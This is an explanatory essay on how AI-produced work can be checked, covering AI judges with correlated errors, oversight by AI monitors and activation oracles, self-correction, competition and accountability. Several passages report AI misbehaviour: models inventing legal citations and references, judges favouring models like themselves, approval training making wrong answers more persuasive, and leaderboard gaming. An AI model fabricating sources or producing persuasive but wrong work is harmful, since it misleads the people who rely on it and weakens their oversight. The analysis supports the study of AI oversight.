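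A reliable result on one set of code may not apply to another. The software company Snowflake wanted to know whether public benchmark results applied to its own code, which is mostly in Java and C++, while SWE-bench uses much smaller Python projects. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks made from changes its engineers had merged. The best agent solved 62 of them at least once in three tries, so strong models did well on unfamiliar code too. But across the agents, 80% of attempts at changes in Java alone passed, compared with 55% for changes that involved both Java and C++. One average score would have hidden that difference. Snowflake's hidden tests also have the weakness that METR found, since passing them doesn't show that an engineer would accept the code.

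The Swedish trial's results apply to similar screening programmes much better than any software test's could, because the trial measured what happened to real patients with real radiologists. However, it took place in one country with one AI product and one type of mammography machine, and the software was already in use in 2021. A developer can release several new versions during such a trial.

A hospital that receives an update could run it on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses it knows. This would take hours instead of years and would show whether the new version misses cancers that the old one marked. It wouldn't show whether radiologists respond to the new marks in the same way, and a change in their response could undo the benefit the trial measured.

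## Can another AI do the checking?

Reports, business plans and research proposals rarely come with a test suite, and a trial like the Swedish one takes years. Other AI systems can check this work as fast as AI produces it, which people can't. A firm whose agents write twice as many reports can have other agents check twice as many, for little more than the cost of the computing.

This adds evidence only if the second system catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20% of wrong reports, and a report passes only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the wrong reports. If they miss exactly the same ones, the joint rate stays at 20% and the second checker is useless. For cases in between,

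share that both miss = f² + ρ·f·(1 − f)

where f is the share that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation ρ | Wrong reports that both checkers pass, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 72 |
| 0.4 | 104 |
| 0.56 | 130 |
| 1 | 200 |

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

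When AI models make the same mistakes, using one to grade another distorts the scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, so another model's wrong answer counted as right whenever both had made the same mistake. This overrated models weaker than the one that supplied the key. It also underrated stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

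In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged whether other models' answers were correct, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and Llama got 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee fair judgments.

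Two studies from 2026 found the same problem in newer models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models agreed in 319 of 1,000 cases, and in 29 of those they were all wrong, so their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The nine models' majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

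Kohli converts the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested stronger judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges picked the better of two responses, and a benchmark supplied the reference answers.

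| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, with two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six, plus the five open models with one prompt each | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

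The three strong judges were equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent ones, but their majority vote was still the most accurate, so independence can't make up for weak judges. Hossain and colleagues say in their introduction that the mixed panel was the most accurate, but that was true only on their second set of questions, about safety, where it scored 71.3%.

Mistakes in the reference answers could explain some of the correlation among strong judges. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong and each judge independently makes a real error on 4% of the questions. Each judge will then match the reference answers about 92% of the time, and the measured correlation will be about 0.46, because each wrong reference answer counts as an error for nearly every judge. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among their ten open-model judges.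 But those judges disagree with the reference answers on more than a third of the questions, so a few wrong labels matter much less for them.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the same problem. It found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, but could not determine how much of this overlap came from disagreement among the human raters. The 0.56 may therefore be too high, though many labels would have to be wrong to explain all of it.

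A firm can choose its own checkers without settling this. It can give two of them 100 reports with known errors and count how many errors both miss.

### Can a model correct its own work?

A model that rereads its own answer is likely to miss its own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. Asking the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer removes random slips, but *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error learned in training will recur in every sample.

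By 2025 the evidence was more mixed. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the written reasoning of open models and found that the models often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the mistake. But planted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) still described unaided self-correction as rare, and attributed the progress to training with outside feedback.

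Newer models do more of this, but feedback still makes a large difference. GPT-5.6-Sol could repair Enomoto's arguments once Lean had exposed the gaps, so finding the errors seems to have been the hard part. Having a model review its own work is worthwhile because it takes little effort and removes some mistakes, but the review shouldn't count as an independent check.

### Judging proposals that nobody has tried

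AI checking is hardest to assess when there is no agreed answer to compare it with. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident. For each pair, a judge has to say which proposal the researchers preferred.

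The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on about 55 of 92 pairs, or 60%. Random guessing would agree on about 46, or 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and luck probably raised the highest of the many scores.

One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance, estimating that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal while Fable 5 used little computation and couldn't search the web. The objection has some merit, since Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more computation.

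Newer models have not done better. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two scored near chance and one scored below it. In *AI #195*, Zvi reports that scores have declined over time once a shortcut in the benchmark is removed, especially for OpenAI's models. He suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy from the people who supplied the labels. Guessing would give a score near 50%, so a score reliably below that would support his explanation. With 92 pairs, however, a score as low as about 40% is compatible with guessing.

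Models do much better when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for eight AI research tasks and saw the results as it went. It used the computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best recruited expert on each task. This is good evidence that it can learn from experiments, but little evidence about whether it can pick the better of two untested proposals.

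AI judges may also err more in one direction than the other. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals for *SoundnessBench*, reconstructed from conference submissions that human reviewers had scored for soundness. Models were persistently too optimistic about the proposals. Optimism is the worse error for a checker because it raises the false-pass rate.

### Does it help if the checkers argue?

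Baig and colleagues also measured how discussion affected agreement between human judges. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Agreement rose from 53% before the discussions to 68% afterwards, but the second figure includes only strongly confident judgements, so part of the rise may come from dropping the unsure ones.

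The comparison was always with the other pair, so the result was not simply due to partners persuading each other. Some researchers had disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can correct. Two copies of one model may benefit less from discussion because they are more likely to misread the same sentence in the same way.

First Proof offers a small comparison of AI systems with and without AI critics. ProofCouncil, which adds extra checking, solved nine problems in October, while its base model alone solved seven. In June, however, the UCLA harness did no better than the model it mainly relied on. Criticism may well have helped ProofCouncil, but a difference of two problems could also be luck.

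### How to get more out of an AI checker

A firm can start by checking the work with a different model from the one that produced it. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with "activation oracles", models trained to interpret another model's internal activity. They gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Even after being specially trained as a checker, each oracle tended to miss its own fixation, though it tended to catch the other one.

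It also matters what developers reward. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue against training AI reviewers to predict human reviewers' scores, since this produces more scores without any more checking. Their model has reviewers verify a share q of papers and judge the rest by cheap signals such as polish. If the error in those quick judgements varies as much as the papers' true quality does, the correlation between score and quality is

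1 / √(1 + (1 − q))

This is 0.71 if reviewers verify none of the papers, 0.82 if they verify half and 1 if they verify all of them. You et al. give a formula that squares 1 − q, where q is the share of papers verified, and puts the middle figure at 0.89. That would be right if every score averaged a verified and an unverified judgement, but not if half the papers get a verified judgement and the other half an unverified one. An AI system that imitates the scores does not change q.

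You et al. propose instead that AI act as a hostile auditor that looks for faults. Rewarding every objection would produce more objections, so the AI should be rewarded only for faults that somebody confirms. Even a good fault-finder raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a checker flags 90% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones. It will flag 18 wrong claims and 49 right ones, so almost three quarters of its objections will be mistaken.

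False alarms do little harm if each objection comes with evidence that a person can inspect quickly. A reader can confirm "The report gives sales of $4.2 million, but cell F12 gives $2.4 million" in a few seconds, whereas "The sales figures look doubtful" gives them nothing specific to check. To produce specific objections, the checker needs the spreadsheet and a way to run calculations as well as the finished report.

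An explanation is not evidence in this sense. At the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but You and colleagues report that authors could get past it with made-up justifications. Liu and colleagues propose that AI systems set out their claims, supporting evidence and limits in a fixed format that also records who has checked each part. Later users could then build on earlier checks, provided the people who signed them off had actually done them.

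When people can't inspect everything, they can concentrate on cases where models disagree. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used a language model to classify research papers, had a second model repeat the work and a person examine a sample of the disagreements. The person sided with the original model on 96 of 131 labels. This uses a reviewer's time efficiently, but it can't reveal errors that both models make. Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong 29 times, and a person who looked only at disagreements would have missed all of those errors. A random sample of the cases where the models agree is therefore also worth some of the reviewer's time.

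### People look less carefully after a machine has looked

Fahn and Li point to evidence from algorithm-assisted evaluation that people check work less carefully when an algorithm has already checked it. They don't say how large the effect is, but it wouldn't have to be very large to do damage.

Suppose a manager working alone misses 20% of wrong reports. The firm adds an AI checker that misses 30%, and the manager now reads only what it passes. If she reads as carefully as before and her misses are independent of the AI's, 6% of wrong reports get through. If she starts skimming and misses 80% of the wrong reports that reach her, 24% get through, which is more than when she worked alone.

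Fahn and Li treat this as a response to incentives. Once people think the system has checked the work, they expect to gain less from checking it again. Sometimes they are right. If the AI checker catches 99% of errors, the remaining risk may justify only a quick look. But people may also relax just because a check has taken place, without knowing how much it catches. A firm can reduce this risk by having the manager record her own verdict before she sees the machine's, or by occasionally slipping in a report with a known error. Both take up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

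### Where AI checking works well

AI checkers are most useful when their findings come with evidence that others can test, such as an input that makes a faulty program crash. A checker that is wrong nine times out of ten can still be worth using, because people can test its findings and discard the false ones. This is how AI models could expose faults in Lean's kernel even though nobody would accept their word on whether the kernel is sound.

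The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The institute had not planted a way in, so the weaknesses the model found were unintended. The test was whether the model had gained access, so nobody needed to judge how convincing its account was.

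A failed attack is much weaker evidence. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, even though the network was vulnerable. Similarly, a program may still have bugs when an AI reviewer finds none.

Checking citations is another good use of an automated checker. Fahn and Li mention a 237-page Deloitte Australia report that cited papers that don't exist and led to a partial refund to the government. A program can look up every reference in a report within minutes. It is harder to check whether a real source supports the claim, because the checker has to understand both. Access to documents doesn't guarantee that understanding. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 research in which legal AI tools that looked up sources still gave false information in response to 17% to 33% of queries.

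The checker can make its mistakes easy to catch by quoting the passage it relies on. If ChatGPT had quoted its source in its solution to First Proof's Problem 5, a mathematician could have quickly seen that it had changed "almost everywhere" to "everywhere".

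## Does competition separate good AI work from bad?

Customers and competitors have reasons to look for mistakes in AI work. A competitor gains by exposing an error, and a customer who finds one can take the next order elsewhere. If this happens often enough, suppliers of bad work lose money without anyone having to organise a check. But this only works if customers or competitors can eventually tell whether the work is good.

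Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished goods that buyers can judge before paying from goods they can judge only by using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added qualities that buyers may never learn. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which feels the same to the patient afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased.

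| When the buyer learns the quality | Economists' term | Example from AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Before paying | Search good | A van route with its distances listed |
| After using it | Experience good | A fee calculator that overcharges customers, who complain |
| Possibly never | Credence good | A five-year business strategy |

### When buyers can't tell the difference

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) used second-hand cars to show how bad goods can drive out good ones. Suppose some sellers of AI-written reports check their work carefully and others don't. A careful report costs $110 to make and is worth $190 to the buyer, while a careless one costs $20 and is worth $100. If half the reports are careful and buyers can't tell which, a report is worth $145 to them on average, so that is the most they will pay.

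| Share of careful reports | Most that buyers will pay | Profit on a careful report | Profit on a careless report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $145 | $35 | $125 |
| 30% | $127 | $17 | $107 |
| 10% | $109 | −$1 | $89 |
| 0% | $100 | −$10 | $80 |

Careless sellers always earn $90 more per report than careful ones, so their number grows and careful sellers start doing less careful work. The price falls as the share of careful reports falls. Once fewer than one report in nine is careful, the price is below $110 and the remaining careful sellers leave.

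With these figures, care costs $90 and adds $90 in value, so buyers and sellers together lose nothing when it disappears. If a careful report were worth $220, they would lose a total of $30 each time a careless report replaced a careful one. Careless sellers would still earn $90 more, so the market would still collapse.

Repeat business can prevent the collapse if customers notice bad work. Suppose a supplier with a good reputation charges $150 per report, makes $40 profit on each careful one, and expects a satisfied customer to order 24 more. Cutting corners on one report saves $90 but risks $960 in future profit, so it is profitable only if the customer has less than about a 9% chance of noticing. Customers would probably notice a broken fee calculator, but a supplier of five-year strategies could cut corners for years before they noticed.

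### Two companies, one refutation

Mathematics is a good setting for competition because rivals can check a proof without waiting for anyone to use it. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis about a problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values for n variables meets a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. They hypothesized that for some constant ε above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(εn) steps.

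On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that needs fewer, and Anthropic published its own within hours. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same bound for both:

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

The fraction log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn, however small ε is.

Both refutations came with Lean proofs. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stefan Szeider's reminder that people still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the paper's claim. A second proof helps most with this check, because if the two companies wrote their formal statements separately, a mistranslation like the one Tao missed would have had to happen twice.

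How much the second proof adds depends on how much it differs from the first. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* calls the two proofs almost identical. However, Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, found that OpenAI's algorithm falls outside the class of methods that contains Anthropic's, so it isn't a rewording of the same construction.

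Majdoddin's paper, finished four days after the announcements, also shows how quickly outsiders can establish what a result is worth. It calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. Even after Majdoddin's improvements, the estimate for 3-SAT in general is 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. Two other outsiders had calculated related figures for easier comparisons, and Majdoddin's model reproduces those figures. Neither company had claimed that its algorithm was practical, but a reader of the headlines might have assumed it was.

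Hundreds of published results assumed the hypothesis, so researchers who relied on it had good reason to look for mistakes in the refutations. Brunner and colleagues, who work in this field, accepted the refutations and began repairing the affected results. They show that an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990 gives nearly the same limits in many cases.

OpenAI had also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, to examine its proof. The three wrote that their participation was not a certification and asked for all the raw data, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Paturi said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), "A company's announcement cannot substitute for the community's assessment."

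A day before the announcement, AGMAI, an independent mathematics panel at the Institute for Advanced Study, had advised companies not to choose in advance who sees their results first. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* lists the panel's reasons, including unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. Williams said the reviewers were unpaid and had signed no confidentiality agreement, which addresses part of the concern. Anthropic's proof addresses more of it, because OpenAI had no say in what its competitor published.

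### Other proofs, and results nobody races for

Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how the same two companies released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, both with Lean versions. The proofs show that the permanent of a matrix, unlike the similar-looking determinant, can't be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size.

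Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have proved again that OpenAI's faster method can multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations. The evidence that no method can do better is OpenAI's own November proof, with its Lean formalisation.

Researchers who try to improve a result also have to work through it. *Authorship in the AI Age* mentions that Will Sawin of Princeton strengthened an OpenAI result soon after its announcement, giving an explicit exponent where the original had none. Someone who builds on a proof this way is more likely to find a gap than someone who reads only the abstract.

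But competition can also reward speed over evidence. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) recounts that the model had found existing answers online and that he deleted the post. In September 2026 OpenAI first described its Navier–Stokes result on a press call, without publishing the proof. The Next Web contrasts this with two mathematicians working on closely related problems, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had posted preprints with Lean code that anyone could check.

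Most AI work attracts no rivals. A refutation of a famous hypothesis gets a competing proof and several analyses within a week, but few people would gain from finding an error in one of the more than 700 other manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. A firm's internal report has even fewer readers with a reason to challenge it.

### Who found the enzyme system first?

Two teams that reach the same result provide good evidence for it only if neither learned it from the other. The dispute over the CRISPR-like enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is partly about whether that condition was met.

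Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

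In The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them. If so, those transcripts couldn't have reached the search by either route. Outsiders can't easily confirm this because the evidence is in Anthropic's training data and access logs.

The dispute affects how much credit Claude deserves and how strongly the discovery supports the claim that AI agents can find such systems by themselves, but not whether the repeats exist. It could also make competition less effective, because scientists who fear that an AI supplier might become a rival have a reason to keep unpublished work away from its models, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong.

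### Fourteen bids for one manuscript

In July 2026 fourteen American publishers bid for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a first crime novel by Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas. Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, offered more than $2 million for it and a second book. By the end of the month his agents had withdrawn the manuscript. They could no longer confirm how he had produced it, according to an email quoted in Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026).

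Falade denies using AI to write or revise the book, and nobody has published conclusive evidence that he did. Solym (2026) reports in *Scandale et soupçons d'IA* that an editor raised possible signs of AI use partway through the submissions. The agency then questioned Falade and found his explanation clear and credible. It says that parts of his account no longer matched at a meeting on 29 July, and it ended the relationship. It has not published the passages in question or said what had changed in his account.

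Publishers can judge a novel's prose before they buy it. The agent Marc Gerald still calls the book remarkable, however it was written. But bidders in the auction were also buying a claim about who wrote it, which they couldn't verify by reading it. The claim matters commercially because, as *Guilty Until Proven Human* (SmarterArticles, 2026) explains, material without enough human authorship has no copyright protection in the United States. Using AI as a tool doesn't automatically remove that protection, but a buyer has to know how the author used it.

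All fourteen bidders judged the same text, so their bids don't amount to fourteen independent checks. In an auction, a publisher that insisted on seeing drafts could also lose the book to one that didn't. This may be a reason for agents and publishers to set common rules, which the literary scout Kelly Farber calls for in *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*.

Falade's evidence includes time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages. La Nación's *Por sospechas de uso de IA, se cae un contrato millonario* reports that he posted texts and emails from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He says he used AI only for research, with a model on his own computer. According to Reporter.gr's *Συγγραφέας κινδυνεύει να χάσει συμφωνία $2 εκατ*, that tool doesn't keep an extensive search history, so its records may do little to support or contradict him. He also sees racial bias in the treatment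 of Black authors with large deals. Solym notes that nothing public establishes whether bias influenced the decisions.

Most of the public evidence against him was about style. Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, lists odd metaphors, flat prose and sentences built on contrasts, and objects that these criticisms would fit a great deal of human writing. He recommends that writers keep a version history, since it is hard to invent weeks of edits after an accusation. That is sensible, but someone who planned to deceive could prepare the edits in advance.

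A second case suggests that drafts may not be enough to establish authorship. In November an agent withdrew support from Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's novel *Wild Horse Country*, although Mertens had shown the agent eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. Kathleen Schmidt reprinted the agent's letter on Substack. Mertens denies using AI, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. When AI can produce drafts as easily as finished chapters, drafts no longer separate honest authors from dishonest ones, just as tailored proposals stopped separating freelancers.

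Readers aren't much help either. SmarterArticles describes an experiment in which 119 people saw pairs of excerpts from detective fiction, one by a human and one rewritten by GPT-4.1. They identified the GPT-4.1 version in 297 of 595 attempts (49.9%), no better than guessing. This result doesn't support the article's conclusion about professional editors, because the participants had 90 seconds to compare two excerpts of about 100 words each, while an editor reads a whole book.

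Software did much better on the same excerpts, and the best program was right about 98% of the time. But if 50 of 1,000 manuscripts are by AI and a detector is right 98% of the time about both kinds, it will flag 49 AI manuscripts and 19 human ones, so more than a quarter of the flagged authors will be innocent.

### When a false report costs almost nothing

Software projects and companies often pay outsiders who find security flaws, in schemes called *bug bounties*. These outsiders compete and earn money only for real flaws, so the scheme should reward good work. For many years, well-written reports also deserved a careful reading, because clear writing usually came with careful analysis.

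*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the bug bounty scheme for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports submitted to the scheme were low-quality AI output, and only about 5% were valid. In January 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the scheme would end, to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports.

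If both percentages refer to the same reports, 75 of every 100 were invalid but not identified as AI output. Some of those may also have come from AI, but it would be wrong to blame AI for the whole burden. If each report took an hour to review, the maintainers would have spent 20 hours for each valid report.

The weakness of the bounty scheme is that a bad report wastes the reviewer's time but costs the hunter almost nothing. Suppose a bounty is worth $1,000 and an invented report costs $1 to generate. If the report has even a 1% chance of acceptance, submitting it brings in $10 on average. Hunters will then send as many as they can, even though 99 out of 100 will be rejected.

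A deposit of $20, which the hunter loses if the report is rejected, would reverse the incentive. The expected loss on an invented report would be 0.99 × $20 + $1, or about $21, against the expected gain of $10. A hunter with a 50% chance of being right would still expect to make nearly $490. But a deposit would also discourage beginners and people for whom $20 is a lot of money, and some of them find real bugs.

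Projects can instead require evidence that is easy to check, such as an input that makes the program crash. This requirement excludes flaws that are hard to demonstrate, but it shifts the work back to the person making the claim.

### Competing for votes

AI companies also compete on public leaderboards. The best known is Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Their votes determine the ranking. Visitors seldom check the answers, so a model can rise by giving more pleasing ones. Similarly, in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing.

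*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the rules could distort the ranking further. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The operators disputed parts of the paper, but the statistical problem with publishing only the best score is easy to reproduce.

Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 5 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will on average be about 10 points above their true level. A company that submits only one version gets no such bonus. Even if the voters are honest, the leaderboard will favour companies that submit more versions, just as an agent that submits the same faulty work ten times has more chances of getting it accepted.

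### Contests with a scoring date

Forecasting contests avoid the problem of pleasing answers, because everyone agrees beforehand on a question and a date when its answer will be known. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

If a forecaster believes that deliveries have a 70% chance of rising next year, and says so, the expected score is

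0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

Claiming 95% would raise it to about 0.27. The best strategy is therefore to state one's real belief, and a persuasive explanation earns nothing.

This holds only if the prize depends on the score itself. If the whole prize goes to the winner, a forecaster may do better by gambling. Someone who says 100% for ten independent events, each with a 70% chance, has about a 3% chance of a perfect score, which would beat every honest entrant. Contests with many questions and prizes for average performance reduce this incentive.

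Prediction markets replace the judges with traders. A contract might pay $1 if deliveries rise and nothing if they don't. If it costs 60 cents, a trader who has good reason to think the chance is 80% expects to make 20 cents on each contract. Buying then pushes the price up. Anyone who finds an error in the market's estimate can profit from correcting it if enough other people are trading.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. In October 2025 it reported an adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. It extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. Models have improved a great deal since that report, but results lag behind the newest models because forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes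 are known.

A good score may also be weaker evidence of a forecaster's own judgement than it seems. A system that repeats the current market price will often score well, although it adds no information. Contest organisers can guard against this by asking questions that no market covers, or by measuring how much a forecast improves on the price.

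## What does it add to hold someone responsible?

Someone who is accountable for work usually has to explain their mistakes and put them right. A forecaster who gets a question wrong loses points, and a supplier whose mistakes come to light may lose customers, but neither necessarily has to explain the mistake or fix it.

Accountability can lead to a check, though it isn't one itself. For example, a manager who has to sign the delivery firm's report has a reason to open the spreadsheet. Readers who doubt the sentence about deliveries also know whom to ask. If the sentence turns out to be false, someone has the job of correcting it and telling the people who relied on it.

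### When a penalty makes checking worthwhile

Suppose a consultant uses AI to draft a report for a client. Checking the draft takes time worth $400 and cuts the chance of a serious error from 20% to 2%. If an error comes to light, the consultant pays a penalty of $10,000. If d is the share of errors that come to light, checking lowers the expected penalty by

(0.20 − 0.02) × d × $10,000 = $1,800 × d

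| Errors that come to light | Expected penalty without checking | Expected penalty with checking | Saving | Worth $400? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $600 | $60 | $540 | Yes |
| 10% | $200 | $20 | $180 | No |

The consultant breaks even on the check when about 22% of errors are discovered. If 10% are discovered, the check is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds $22,000 or the check costs less than $180.

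If every serious error costs the client $10,000, whether or not anyone traces it to the report, the $400 check prevents $1,800 of expected harm. But at 10%, the consultant will still skip it.

Better AI also weakens the consultant's incentive to check. If the chance of an error falls from 20% to 4%, and the check still removes nine errors in ten, checking saves the consultant only $108 on average, even when 30% of errors come to light. If an error does $10,000 of harm, the check prevents only $360 of harm on average, so skipping it is sensible. If an error does $100,000 of harm, the check prevents $3,600 on average, but the consultant still saves only $108 unless the penalty rises too.

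People also decide whether to check based on how often they think errors occur. A consultant who has read many fluent drafts and thinks that only 1% contain a serious error would expect the check to save at most $90, even if every error were discovered. Raising the penalty does little to make people check if they don't expect to pay it.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best record of what happens to people who don't check AI-generated work. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent decisions that look genuine. American lawyers were responsible for the accuracy of their filings long before AI, and KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) explains that they are responsible however they produce them.

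Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. One of its earliest entries is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, in which two lawyers cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

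Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November. These are mostly decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and many ended with only a warning. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October:

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
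| Involving people who represented themselves | 885 |
| Involving lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers' entries with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers' entries with a sum of money to pay | 158 |

The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, although these figures include both fines and payments towards other people's legal fees. In the consultant's case, a $3,000 penalty would make the $400 check worthwhile only if more than 74% of errors were discovered.

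For a lawyer, a fine may be the least serious consequence. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, in a decision that clients can read.

Many invented citations probably go undetected. The Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a dispute over a Labrador called Kyra, in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm missed the error and repeated the citations in a draft order, which a judge signed. The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks thousands of similar errors may have escaped notice.

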